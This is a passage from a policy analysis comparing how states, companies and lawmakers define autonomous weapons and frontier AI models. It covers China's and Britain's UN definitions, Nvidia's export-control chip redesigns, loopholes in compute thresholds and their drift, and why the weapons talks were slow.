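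In *What we talk about when we talk about autonomous weapons*, Acheson (2016) complained that many delegations asked for clear definitions while apparently looking for ones "so futuristic as to be implausible", which would never affect a weapon they might build. France's paper of that year fits this description. It defined LAWS as weapons with no human supervision and no communication link to the chain of command, probably able to teach themselves, and added that they "do not currently exist". UNIDIR noted that this seems to exclude a weapon that communicates with its commander from time to time. The Dutch definition of 2017 covered only weapons whose attack nobody could stop after launch, and the Dutch government itself saw no reason why a state would want a weapon intrinsically outside human control.

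In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) object that such definitions let a government renounce machines that nobody has while it develops others. They quote the British group Article 36, which thought that Britain's promise not to build fully autonomous weapons "could appear progressive" without limiting its weapons programmes at all. In *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, Wyatt (2020) expects national definitions to keep differing at least as long as the debate is about a ban, because states have a clear incentive to describe autonomy in their own way.

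### Why they might be sincere

UNIDIR also made the main counterargument, that people choose definitions according to what worries them. Someone worried about accountability will define the weapon by what the human does, while someone worried about accidents will stress learning and unpredictability and see little point in including a gun that has behaved the same way for decades.

Some of the words are also ambiguous. In the Future of Life Institute's *Problem defining autonomous weapons*, the researcher Heather Roff asked whether "select" in the US directive means "select" or only "detect". A munition that senses a single radar and dives at it has detected a target but had no others to choose from. Mei Ching Liu, writing about the September 2025 session for RSIS, a Singapore research school that had observers there, found the same problem with "identify". Some states took it to include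 everything from finding a new target to matching the intended one, while others took it to mean only the matching. Two governments could therefore disagree about the wording even if they want the definition to cover the same weapons.

Liu also reported that the states opposed to the word "lethal" became more willing to compromise once a proposed wording covered injury and damage to objects as well as death, which suggests that they objected to what the word left out. The Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare*, from the US military academy at West Point, attributes much of the disagreement between states to differing ideas of what an autonomous weapon is, some of which include only machines that no human can control.

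Narrow definitions have also come from countries that were not known for developing these weapons. Wyatt lists seven states that the public believed were developing them in 2020 (the United States, South Korea, China, Russia, India, Britain and Israel), and neither the Netherlands nor Norway is among them. The Dutch government justified its narrow definition by arguing that people control an attack if they choose the type of target, the weapon, the place and the time, even when nobody supervises the last seconds. In 2017 Norway excluded highly automatic weapons already in service because they operate within tight limits of space and time. Both countries had some interest in a narrow definition, since they belong to NATO and their forces also need missile defences, but a country without that interest could accept their reasons.

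### Four tests

Either account can explain almost any definition taken alone. Four questions help to separate them, though each has a weakness.

- Does the proposed line fall just above the party's own systems? The strategic account predicts that it will. But a party also knows its own systems best, and may be the first to notice when a draft covers something harmless.
- Does the party accept a wider definition once the obligations get lighter? If it does, it cared more about the consequences of being covered than about the meaning of the word. This need not be insincere, because covering a harmless system also costs less when the duties are light.
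- Does the party use the same definition at home and abroad, or in one forum and another? A government that calls a weapon autonomous in its own manuals but not in a treaty draft has some explaining to do. Manuals and treaties have different purposes, though, so some difference is normal.
- Is there an independent reason for the narrower line, such as the cost of covering harmless systems, that somebody with nothing to protect would also give? A self-interested party can borrow a good reason, so finding one clears nobody. Finding none is more telling.

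| Party | Own systems just below the line? | Wider definition accepted with lighter duties? | Same definition elsewhere? | Independent reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 list | Yes, far below | Yes | No | Weak |
| UK, 2017 doctrine | Yes, far below | Unclear | Yes | Some |
| US, directive and Geneva | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for guided missiles |
| Russia, Geneva | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | None about the definition |
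| EU Council, 2022 | For some members | No | Partly | Yes |
| France and Germany, EU compute threshold | France yes, Germany no | Yes | Nothing to compare | Yes |
| Opponents of SB 1047 | No | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Negotiators of the RAISE Act | They had none | No | Yes, by design | Yes |

### China and Britain

China's 2018 list of five characteristics comes closest to a definition that only strategy can explain. Wyatt recounts that in April 2018 China became the first permanent member of the Security Council to endorse a ban on using autonomous weapons, which campaigners at first greeted as a victory. Under the five characteristics, the ban would hardly have constrained China. Wyatt adds that China was already a major exporter of drones, and that the first characteristic, a lethal payload, would exclude weapons intended mainly for use against vehicles or munitions.

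China offers the clearest example of a definition that differs at home and abroad. Taddeo and Blanchard compare the list it gave the UN in 2018 with a definition the People's Liberation Army used in 2011, which covers weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A drone that finds tanks by image recognition, and that its crew can recall, fits the army's definition but not the one China gave the UN. The army's text was seven years older and was not a proposal about what to prohibit, so its purpose may explain part of the difference. Purpose is unlikely to explain all of it, because no military purpose explains why a weapon should have to be indiscriminate to count as autonomous.

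China's later conduct fits the lighter-duties test. In 2022 it applied the list only to weapons it would prohibit and accepted that a wider group existed. In September 2026 it joined the consensus on a characterisation far wider than its own, in a non-binding report. Its arguments that month were also better. It objected that armies have long used weapons set off by their targets, a real point about over-inclusion that a country without mines could also have made.

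Britain's definition looks almost as narrow, but its history is different. Wyatt finds the requirement that a system understand "higher level intent and direction" in a 2011 Ministry of Defence definition, written three years before the UN talks began and so not to escape a treaty. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish Institute for International Studies, explains that the definition was part of a scale of technical complexity, with "automatic" machines at the bottom, "automated" ones that follow more complex rules in the middle and "autonomous" ones at the top. Britain used the same definition at home and at the expert group's first meeting in 2017, where it won little support.

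The government may still have kept the definition because it was convenient. By 2022 it had adopted wider terms, after criticism from the House of Lords and when no binding rule was close. The change could mean either that the ministry had come to agree with its critics or that it no longer thought the old wording worth defending.

### The United States and Russia

The United States is the strongest counter-example to the claim that regulated parties narrow definitions. The definition in its 2012 directive predates the Geneva talks and covers weapons the navy had used for decades. According to Acheson's 2016 account, American diplomats presented the same definition in Geneva. Instead of narrowing it, they resisted a common standard of human control, arguing that no single standard fits every weapon and that states needed "flexible policy standards".

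The wide definition barely constrains Washington because the directive bans nothing. A treaty that used the same definition to prohibit weapons would constrain it heavily, and the United States has worked to prevent one. Human Rights Watch's *Poll shows strong opposition killer robots* (2019) lists it with Russia, Israel and South Korea as the states that refused to support treaty negotiations in November 2018. The United States therefore doesn't support the claim about scope, but its behavior fits the idea behind that claim, since it protects its weapons where a definition would restrict them.

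Russia acted more bluntly at the same 2018 meeting, using the consensus rule to block the start of negotiations and to cut the time for talks the following year. A government that can block a rule has less need to shape the rule's definition, and Russia's main argument has been that no new restrictions are necessary. Human Rights Watch later named Russia and the United States as the powers that had most notably rejected proposals in the talks. Russia welcomed the 2026 report, including its wide characterisation, which fits the lighter-duties test because the report is not binding.

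### European governments

Some governments in the EU stated their motives in writing. Sweden and Belgium named their own police tools, so their motives don't have to be inferred. It is also hard to call them devious, because scholars who had no police tools of their own were making the same complaint as Sweden.

The Council's position of December 2022 fails the lighter-duties test, because the governments narrowed the definition and the high-risk category together. Its definition also differed from the OECD's, which did not exempt rules that people write by hand, even though most EU countries belong to the OECD. The most likely reason for both changes is cost, since each reduced the number of ordinary programs whose owners would have to work out whether the law applied to them.

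Estonia's record on weapons is harder to explain. In 2021 it suggested a recital leaving lethal autonomous weapons to international law. When the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about those weapons in December 2024, Estonia abstained, as did Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). All five border Russia, Belarus or Ukraine, so they had an obvious security reason not to limit weapons that might help a small army against a large one. That reason is unrelated to how anyone defines autonomy.

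France and Germany are also on record as wanting the EU to raise its compute threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. A higher threshold would have helped Mistral but no German developer on Epoch AI's list. The reported request did not specify a figure, so it is impossible to tell whether either government had one in mind that suited its own firms. Their 2023 proposal fits the lighter-duties test, since they would have accepted a code of conduct for foundation models generally so long as breaking it carried no penalty at first.

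The same two governments also took narrow positions on weapons. France's 2016 definition excluded any weapon with a link to its commanders, and in 2020 Germany described LAWS as systems that "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about their use. These positions offer the nearest thing to a direct comparison between the two fields. In both, France wanted the line drawn above what it or its industry had. But the dispute over the AI threshold concerned particular models that already existed, while the 2016 weapons definition was so far above any existing system that it protected France's rivals just as well.

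Looking for independent reasons does not help much in judging the motive behind the threshold campaign. Yoshua Bengio and other experts, who had no model to protect, also backed a revision, so a request for a higher number is not enough by itself to establish a motive.

### Companies and the bills they opposed

The clearest case of a company arguing that its own product falls outside a category is OpenAI's 2022 paper to EU officials, which attributed the risk to customers' uses of GPT-3. Israel made a similar argument at the Geneva talks in 2018, when it said that humans always decide and that nobody should regard LAWS as "deciding" anything. Both moved responsibility from the system to whoever uses it. But a state remains answerable for a weapon it bought because the commander who uses it belongs to that state, whereas an AI developer escapes responsibility because the customer who uses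 its model is another company.

The pattern mostly disappears in California, because no draft of SB 1047 would have spared the largest laboratories for long. Trade groups were fairly consistent, using the same argument about small models against both SB 1047 and the much lighter SB 53. Their position suited their interests, but independent experts shared part of it. Anthropic supported SB 53 even though the bill covers its own models, which counts against a simple version of the claim, even allowing for the company's interest in binding its rivals.

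The people who renegotiated New York's RAISE Act had no AI models of their own, yet they narrowed its scope and reduced its obligations in the same amendments. A company operating in both New York and California would have good reason to want the two laws to match, and so would a regulator who would otherwise have to explain the difference. Someone may have lobbied for the changes, but the texts show only that the law became narrower and less demanding.

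### Campaigners choose definitions too

Campaigners have no weapons to protect, so the own-systems test doesn't apply to them, but they also define terms with a result in mind. At the 2016 talks Richard Moyes of Article 36 proposed defining autonomous weapons as those "operating without meaningful human control", and Acheson endorsed this as a basic working definition. The definition already implies that these weapons are unacceptable, because hardly any government would defend a weapon that nobody meaningfully controls. Wyatt makes a similar complaint about "killer robot", a deliberately unpleasant name that the campaign has used in the media and in the opinion polls it commissioned. Wyatt thinks the emphasis on killing distracts from systems not designed mainly to use lethal force, including decision aids and cyber weapons.

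Ban campaigners have also argued that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from fighters. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons Put Human Dignity First*, warn that this argument may fail as the technology improves, since a weapon that can make the distinction would become acceptable. They would rather base the case on human dignity. Campaigners used indiscriminateness to justify banning all autonomous weapons, but China's fourth characteristic makes it part of the definition, so a ban would reach almost none.

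The ICRC wants limits on autonomous weapons but defines them without a loaded term, leaving open which of them are objectionable. UNIDIR called the definition "quite neutral" for that reason. This approach is also the riskiest for a state with many such weapons, because all of them could be considered for prohibition once that debate begins.

Other groups may want a wide definition of AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, the healthcare industry, financial services, lawyers and media companies among the established groups whose business AI threatens, any of which might try to influence a central regulator. A professional body that wanted to keep software out of its members' work would have reason to ask for a law that covers simple tools as well as advanced ones.

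### Studies of corporate influence on AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024, for 40 to 60 minutes each, about influence on American rules for general-purpose AI. They spoke with congressional staff, academics, and experts at think tanks and advocacy groups, but approached nobody then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. They counted industry influence as regulatory capture only if it produced a policy that harms the public interest, which excludes lobbying that fails or leads to a good law.

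Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other channel. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the management of information in 9. Seven experts mentioned the status of industry figures, and seven mentioned the media. Most interviewees still did not think US policy on general-purpose AI had been captured. They mainly feared that regulation would be weak or absent.

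Only a small part of the study concerns definitions. One interviewee, a researcher at a European think tank, described attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its open-source exemption and raising compute thresholds, and Wei and colleagues also cite a press report. This supports the account of how parties pushed on the Act's thresholds, but it is weak evidence of a general habit. The interviews are also almost three years old and predate most of the American state bills.

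The study is more useful as a warning about inferring motives. The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory of capture holds that established firms want strict rules because these keep new competitors out, so a large AI company should favour a wide scope that includes start-ups. If companies instead want weak regulation, as others fear, the same company should favour a narrow scope that leaves out its own models. If both requests are taken as signs of self-interest, no request could be evidence against it. In a single letter, the trade groups asked that SB 53 cover small developers, which would fit Stigler's theory, and that it exempt some big models, which would fit the fear of weak rules.

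*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* disputes that the classic theory applies to this industry. It argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules that keep competitors out, though large ones have often turned existing rules to their advantage. The state bills are broadly consistent with that argument, because their revenue thresholds rose, which spared smaller competitors.

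Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, reach a much harsher conclusion than Wei's interviewees. They searched news articles published around large international AI events for signs of what they call corporate capture, and counted 249 instances. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they identified 27 established patterns and likened the methods to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The most common kinds of capture were shaping public debate, and evading existing law or contesting its meaning. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most frequent justifications.

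Press coverage is a reasonable source on which methods companies use in public. It is much weaker evidence of whether a method worked, since that requires comparing a law's drafts with what each party asked for, which neither study did for definitions.

### How states with weapons programmes vote

If military capability shapes states' positions, their UN votes should reflect it. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) is the official record of the December 2024 vote, in which 166 states voted in favour, 3 voted against and 15 abstained. Human Rights Watch said that many of those voting against or abstaining had been investing heavily in military AI.

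Wyatt's list of seven likely developers allows a rough check. Russia voted against the resolution, China, India and Israel abstained, and Britain, South Korea and the United States did neither. That makes four of the seven that opposed it or abstained, compared with 14 of the UN's other 186 members, or about 8 percent. The gap is large, but seven states are a small group, and the list is based on what the public believed in 2020. The 14 others include Ukraine, which was at war, and Fiji and Nicaragua, which nobody had suspected of having a programme.

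Ondřej Rosendorf studied the question more systematically in *Campaign to stop 'killer robots'* (2018), a master's thesis at Charles University in Prague. Rosendorf coded governments' statements in several UN forums and estimated each government's preferred outcome. The thesis then applied the median voter theorem, which predicts that a group deciding by majority will settle on the position of its middle member. It predicted a compromise with moderate obligations, such as a framework convention or a moratorium. Governments had agreed on neither by the end of 2026. The theorem assumes that the middle member's vote is decisive, but in the CCW the least willing member can block agreement.

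In a later article, Rosendorf examines what predicts support for a ban. In a passage from the conclusion quoted on Altmetric, a site that tracks discussion of research, Rosendorf warns that getting Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States to take part will be "exceedingly difficult" if campaigners keep insisting on prohibition. These are the four states that refused to support treaty negotiations in 2018.

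Opposition to resolutions on autonomous weapons grew slightly in the General Assembly's disarmament committee after 2024, while abstentions fell. In November 2024 the committee passed one by 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. A year later it passed another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States joined Russia the same day in opposing two other resolutions on the military use of AI.

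In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) attributes the great powers' reluctance to regulate to rivalry, military advantage and the wish to keep their status. These motives explain fairly well why they resist a treaty, but not how they define the weapons. China and the United States compete for the same advantage, yet China gave the UN one of the narrowest descriptions of an autonomous weapon and the United States gave one of the widest.

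## How do systems and companies fall outside a definition after it is adopted?

A party that loses the argument over a definition can still practice avoidance by changing its product until the definition no longer applies. Drift happens when the same words come to cover more or fewer things because technology or prices have changed, even if nobody is trying to avoid the definition. It can be hard to tell avoidance from drift, since a developer that trains a model with less compute may be trying to save money, stay outside a law's scope, or both.

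### Chips built to the number

The best-documented case of avoidance concerns AI chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for exporting the most powerful ones to China. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 for processing speed (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both limits, with a speed score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600.

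Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a similar substitute for the newer H100. The rule covered only chips that met both of its conditions, so a chip that missed one fell outside it. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

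The department rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-exchange limit, so a speed score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. It also added lower limits based partly on performance density (the speed score divided by the chip's area), to stop buyers from getting round the rule by combining many small, efficient chips. Nvidia then designed the H20. Its speed score was 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400, and its density was about 2.9, just under the limit of 3.2 for chips of that speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a licence, as did any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange rates. Three months later the government agreed to grant licences.

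To stay within the 2023 limits, Nvidia gave the H20 less than a sixth of the H100's processing speed, so the rule partly worked. But the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which matters for running a finished model, and the limits did not cover memory speed. The government took a year to close an earlier gap in its rules and eighteen months to address this one, even though the Commerce Department could change the rule without a vote in Congress. California's compute threshold can change only if the legislature passes a new law.

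### Remedies for a compute threshold

A threshold on training compute has similar gaps, since a model can gain ability in ways that add little or nothing to the count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four such gaps and proposes a drafting remedy for each. The paper addresses the EU's AI Act and the 2023 US executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but its threshold of 10^26 operations survives in the state laws, so the proposals are still relevant.

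| Gap | Proposed remedy | Effect on a threshold of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute | Threshold stays the same, but the model's total rises |
| Learning from another model, as in distillation | Cover the new model if its "teacher" was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold | 10^25 under the second option |
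| Enlarging a model that is already trained | Lower the threshold by the compute this saves, 20 to 76 percent | 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious |
| Using more compute for each answer | Convert the extra into training compute and add it | Threshold stays the same, but the model's total rises |

The figure of 15 percent comes from scaling laws. In a well-known 2022 study, a model's error fell in proportion to its training compute raised to the power of 0.15, and random variation in the error was about 1 percent. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore treat a 2 percent fall in error as the smallest reliable sign that a model has improved:

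compute needed = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the original

The 15 percent threshold, rounded up from an increase of 14.4 percent, is meant to separate ordinary adaptation from retraining under another name. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than a million at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 altered versions of Meta's Llama, and no regulator could follow them all. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, fine-tuning with 15 percent as many operations costs $15 million, which few small groups could pay.

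The remedy also leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 1.2 × 10^25. The total is above 10^26, but the fine-tuning is only 13 percent of the original training, so it would not count and the model would stay out of scope. California's law would cover the model because it counts all later training.

For distillation, the first option resembles the clause that New York removed from its RAISE Act, and it could burden very small groups. A team of six built Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, from the outputs of ChatGPT and GPT-4. GPT-4 probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, so under this option the team could have faced the EU's systemic-risk duties. Lowering the threshold tenfold would spare more small groups, but the evidence for a factor of ten is weak. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best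 distilled models saved 60 percent of the compute, which would justify a threshold of 4 × 10^25 operations. In another, a distilled model used a fiftieth of the compute. Both options also require the regulator to know about the teacher model, which a company may never have released.

Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the AI Act could still cover a distilled model below 10^25 FLOP because of its capabilities.

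The hardest gap to close is extra compute for inference, which means running a trained model. By the paper's estimates, a model trained with 10^24 operations would normally use about 10^11 to answer a request. If its developer uses 10^14 instead, a thousand times as much, the proposed conversion treats the model as if it had a hundred times more training, or 10^26 operations. But the conversion rate is different for mathematics and programming, where much larger amounts of inference continue to improve results. A customer can also decide how much compute to use for each question, so the same model could be in scope for one request and out of scope for the next.

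Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that developers would use inference mainly to escape a law, because it makes every answer more expensive. They may be right about the motive, but companies have since found commercial reasons to pay for inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists inference, distillation and fine-tuning among the main weaknesses of compute thresholds.

### Is compute worth counting?

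These remedies depend on compute being a useful measure of risk. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that current thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Sara Hooker led the research laboratory of Cohere, a company that builds language models. Cohere also drew on the essay in *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers, so the criticism came from inside the industry that the thresholds regulate.

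Hooker's main evidence is that small models have been catching up. On a public leaderboard, the best scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion. That comparison exaggerates the point a little because it uses parameters rather than compute. Meta trained its model on far more text, so Falcon was 22 times larger but took only about five times as much compute, going by the token counts the two developers published.

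Two models can also have the same compute count even though safety training has made one of them much less dangerous. And no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. A threshold set too low makes regulators examine too many models, and Hooker warns that one set too high becomes "decorative". Hooker would replace the fixed number with one that adjusts each year to the models released, and would combine several measures into a risk index.

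Heim and Koessler replied that the essay lacks nuance about what a threshold is for. They too regard compute as a crude proxy, but they would use it only to decide which models get a closer look. Most alternatives are worse for that purpose, partly because a company can choose tests on which its model does badly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that when companies only have to register with the government, the harm from a bad proxy is that some of them do unnecessary paperwork.

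The reply is convincing about models that a threshold covers by mistake, since a closer look can exclude them, but less convincing about models that a threshold misses. The EU can still designate a model below its threshold. The California and New York laws have no such provision, so they do not cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable it is.

Heim and Koessler also expected improvements after the main training run to remain limited, and thought them unlikely to let a model "leapfrog" others trained with many times more compute. They last revised their paper in August 2024. The next month OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and do better when they have more compute for this.

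In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, offers the rule of thumb that a tenfold increase in inference has the same effect as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform almost like one trained with 10^27 (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), but its training compute would still be below both the EU and the US thresholds. Ord notes that many techniques stop helping well before inference reaches 10,000 times the usual amount, and that the gains are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

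Progress has since sped up. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the best score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. Inference does not explain all of the gains, because training runs also kept growing. Still, the prediction of limited gains looks wrong, at least for tasks with checkable answers.

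How much this weakens compute thresholds depends on how developers use the new compute. If they use it to answer users, Ord thinks the whole approach could fail, because the law would have to regulate uses of a model instead of the model itself. If they use reasoning models to produce better training data, that compute becomes part of training, where a law can count it. The EU does count synthetic training data and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run, because the rest was usually about 1 percent, has held up less well than their general defence of thresholds.

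Ord suggests that one possible fix is for a law to cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developer has trained them to benefit from heavy inference. Ord concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. The rule might also cover a great many models by late 2026, because training models to reason has become routine.

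### A human approval step

A weapon can fall outside the Geneva characterisation of LAWS if its designers add a person who must approve each strike. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a call for treaty negotiations, describes autonomous weapons as firing "without the need for approval or review by a human operator". A drone that finds a tank by itself and waits for a soldier to press a button is therefore outside the definition, whether the soldier studies the image for five minutes or approves the strike in two seconds.

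The wording that delegates accepted in September 2026 makes it harder to avoid the definition by adding a human approval step. The chair explained that the test is what a system "is capable of" doing. If a crew can switch the approval step off, the weapon can still select and engage targets alone, so it should remain in scope. To fall outside the definition, a manufacturer would have to build a weapon that cannot fire without approval. Other governments would struggle to check this, because the difference may be one line of software. Even after an attack, as A News points out, public information does not always establish how far a human was involved.

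Human approval does not take a civilian system out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category, because the Act is also meant to prevent people from trusting a machine's recommendation too readily. The weapons talks are about machines that attack without anyone deciding to, so there a human decision seems to remove the problem.

### Software that advises but does not fire

The same worry applies to decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence and suggest targets to an officer. Israel has reportedly used AI this way in Gaza. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded in 2025 that the characterisation in the rolling text would not cover such systems. Suppose a program lists a hundred buildings as enemy positions, an officer approves the list, and pilots bomb the buildings. The program has done most of the identifying and selecting, but people engage the targets, so no part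 of the process is a LAWS. The EU's draft guidelines close a similar gap for civilian products that a company splits into parts.

Some argue that the expert group could take up advisory software anyway, because its mandate refers to "emerging technologies in the area of" LAWS. SIPRI warns that this might reopen the characterisation and send the talks "back to square one". There is a good case for leaving advisory software out of this text, since a rule for weapons that act alone would fit it badly. A ban on engaging targets without human intervention, for example, would not affect software that never engages targets. Blanchard and Goussac (2025), in *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggest that governments build on the rolling text but also consider the risks common to all uses of AI in decisions to use force.

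There is little sign that any army has adopted advisory software to escape the definition. The 2026 text is not binding, so armies have no obligations under it to escape yet, and commanders have their own reasons to keep a person in charge. Nvidia redesigned its chips because a rule with penalties made the old ones hard to sell. A treaty with binding prohibitions would give weapons manufacturers a similar reason to add a button for a human operator to press.

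### How a fixed number drifts

The computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If smaller developers follow the same trend, a firm whose largest model took 2 × 10^24 operations to train will reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in one year, and a firm at 4 × 10^23 will reach it in two.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed training-compute thresholds by projecting the industry's total compute and how developers will divide it among models of different sizes. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 floating-point operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. Some of those models will be sold only in countries where the rule does not apply, so a regulator might have fewer to supervise.

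When a definition combines a computing threshold with a cost test, a fall in computing prices can leave more models outside it. California's vetoed SB 1047 required both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. Pistillo and Villalobos put the price of 10^26 operations at about $100 million, and at that price the two tests coincide. At half the price, $100 million buys 2 × 10^26 operations, so the cost test excludes every model between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 operations.

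Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023, so the price halves about every 1.7 years. The table starts at $1 per 10^18 operations and follows a developer whose first model takes 10^25 operations. It assumes that the price of cloud computing, which SB 1047 used, falls as fast as the price of chips.

| Years from start | Price of 10^18 operations | Compute needed to meet both tests | Developer's latest model | Cost of that model |
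|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 | $10 million |
| 1 | $0.67 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | $34 million |
| 2 | $0.45 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | $113 million |
| 3 | $0.30 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | $378 million |

The developer passes 10^26 operations after about 17 months, but its models do not cost $100 million until about 23 months, so the cost test delays coverage by about six months. A firm that does not scale up can remain exempt permanently. A model of 1.5 × 10^26 operations costs $150 million at the start and meets both tests, but two years later an identical model costs $68 million and is out of scope.

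The cost test therefore covers fewer models of any given size each year, but the total number it covers can still rise because training runs are growing faster than prices are falling. That growth could slow. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and expects their length to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If growth in compute fell below 49 percent a year, a developer's training costs would fall relative to the test's threshold even if it kept scaling up.

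Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep a regulator's workload stable, much as Hooker's adjustable threshold would. But a model could fall out of scope because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the model's own abilities had not changed. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may prefer to keep secret.

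### Definitions that wait for the future

A compute threshold that covers no models when lawmakers adopt it will usually cover some later, because developers keep using more compute. No model had officially met the 10^26 threshold when Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, and several do now. Definitions of autonomous weapons that describe a future machine may never cover a real weapon.

Blanchard and Goussac write that people in the debate have looked ahead to future weapons since it began. When a UN expert called for national moratoriums in 2013, existing autonomous weapons had caused little public alarm, and governments responded more slowly partly because they regarded fully autonomous ones as "future weapons".

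Whether a definition written for future weapons ever applies depends on the conditions it sets. Britain's 2017 definition required a system to understand higher-level intent. That was a remote prospect at the time, but a drone controlled by a language model might now arguably meet the requirement if an officer told it to keep a road closed until morning and let it decide how. China's 2018 definition required that nobody be able to stop the weapon and that it kill regardless of its target. Better AI does not bring weapons closer to meeting these conditions, because commanders want weapons they can recall and aim.

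## Why did the weapons talks take longer to agree on a definition than the AI lawmakers?

The EU adopted a binding definition of an AI system about three years after the Commission proposed one, and California enacted a frontier-model law less than twenty months after its first bill on the subject. The weapons talks began in 2014 and agreed in September 2026 on a characterisation that has no legal force.

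The weapons talks took longer overall, but counted from the first shared draft, they were slightly faster than the EU lawmakers. In Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation notes that the UN took up autonomous weapons in 2013, before chatbots arrived. For most of the following years, the diplomats had no common draft. The parties to the CCW asked for elements of an instrument only in 2023, and the chair introduced the rolling text in 2024. The group then needed 30 days of formal meetings over three years, according to the machine transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a preparatory meeting in September 2026. It is harder to explain why governments waited a decade to start drafting together, and why the result is not binding.

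Four differences could explain why the weapons talks took longer: how the parties vote, whether they are writing rules for themselves, what they lose if the definition covers their systems, and whether anyone can measure the thing they are defining. The table compares the talks with six other attempts.

| Attempt | Could one party block it? | Did the regulated write the rule? | Cost of inclusion | Countable? | Result |
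|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers, CCW, 1995 | Yes | Yes | Ban | No | Binding protocol |
| Cluster munitions, Oslo and Dublin, 2007–08 | No | Yes | Ban | Yes | Binding treaty in 15 months |
| Cluster munitions, CCW, 2011 | Yes | Yes | Ban on older types | Yes | No agreement |
| AI systems, EU, 2021–24 | No | Partly | Nothing for most, heavy duties for some | No | Binding law in three years |
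| Frontier models, SB 1047, 2024 | Governor only | No | Safeguards and audits | Yes | Vetoed |
| Frontier models, SB 53, 2025 | Governor only | No | Published safety practices, incident reports | Yes | Binding law |
| Autonomous weapons, CCW, 2014–26 | Yes | Yes | Undecided | No | Non-binding text in 12 years |

### Consensus and majority

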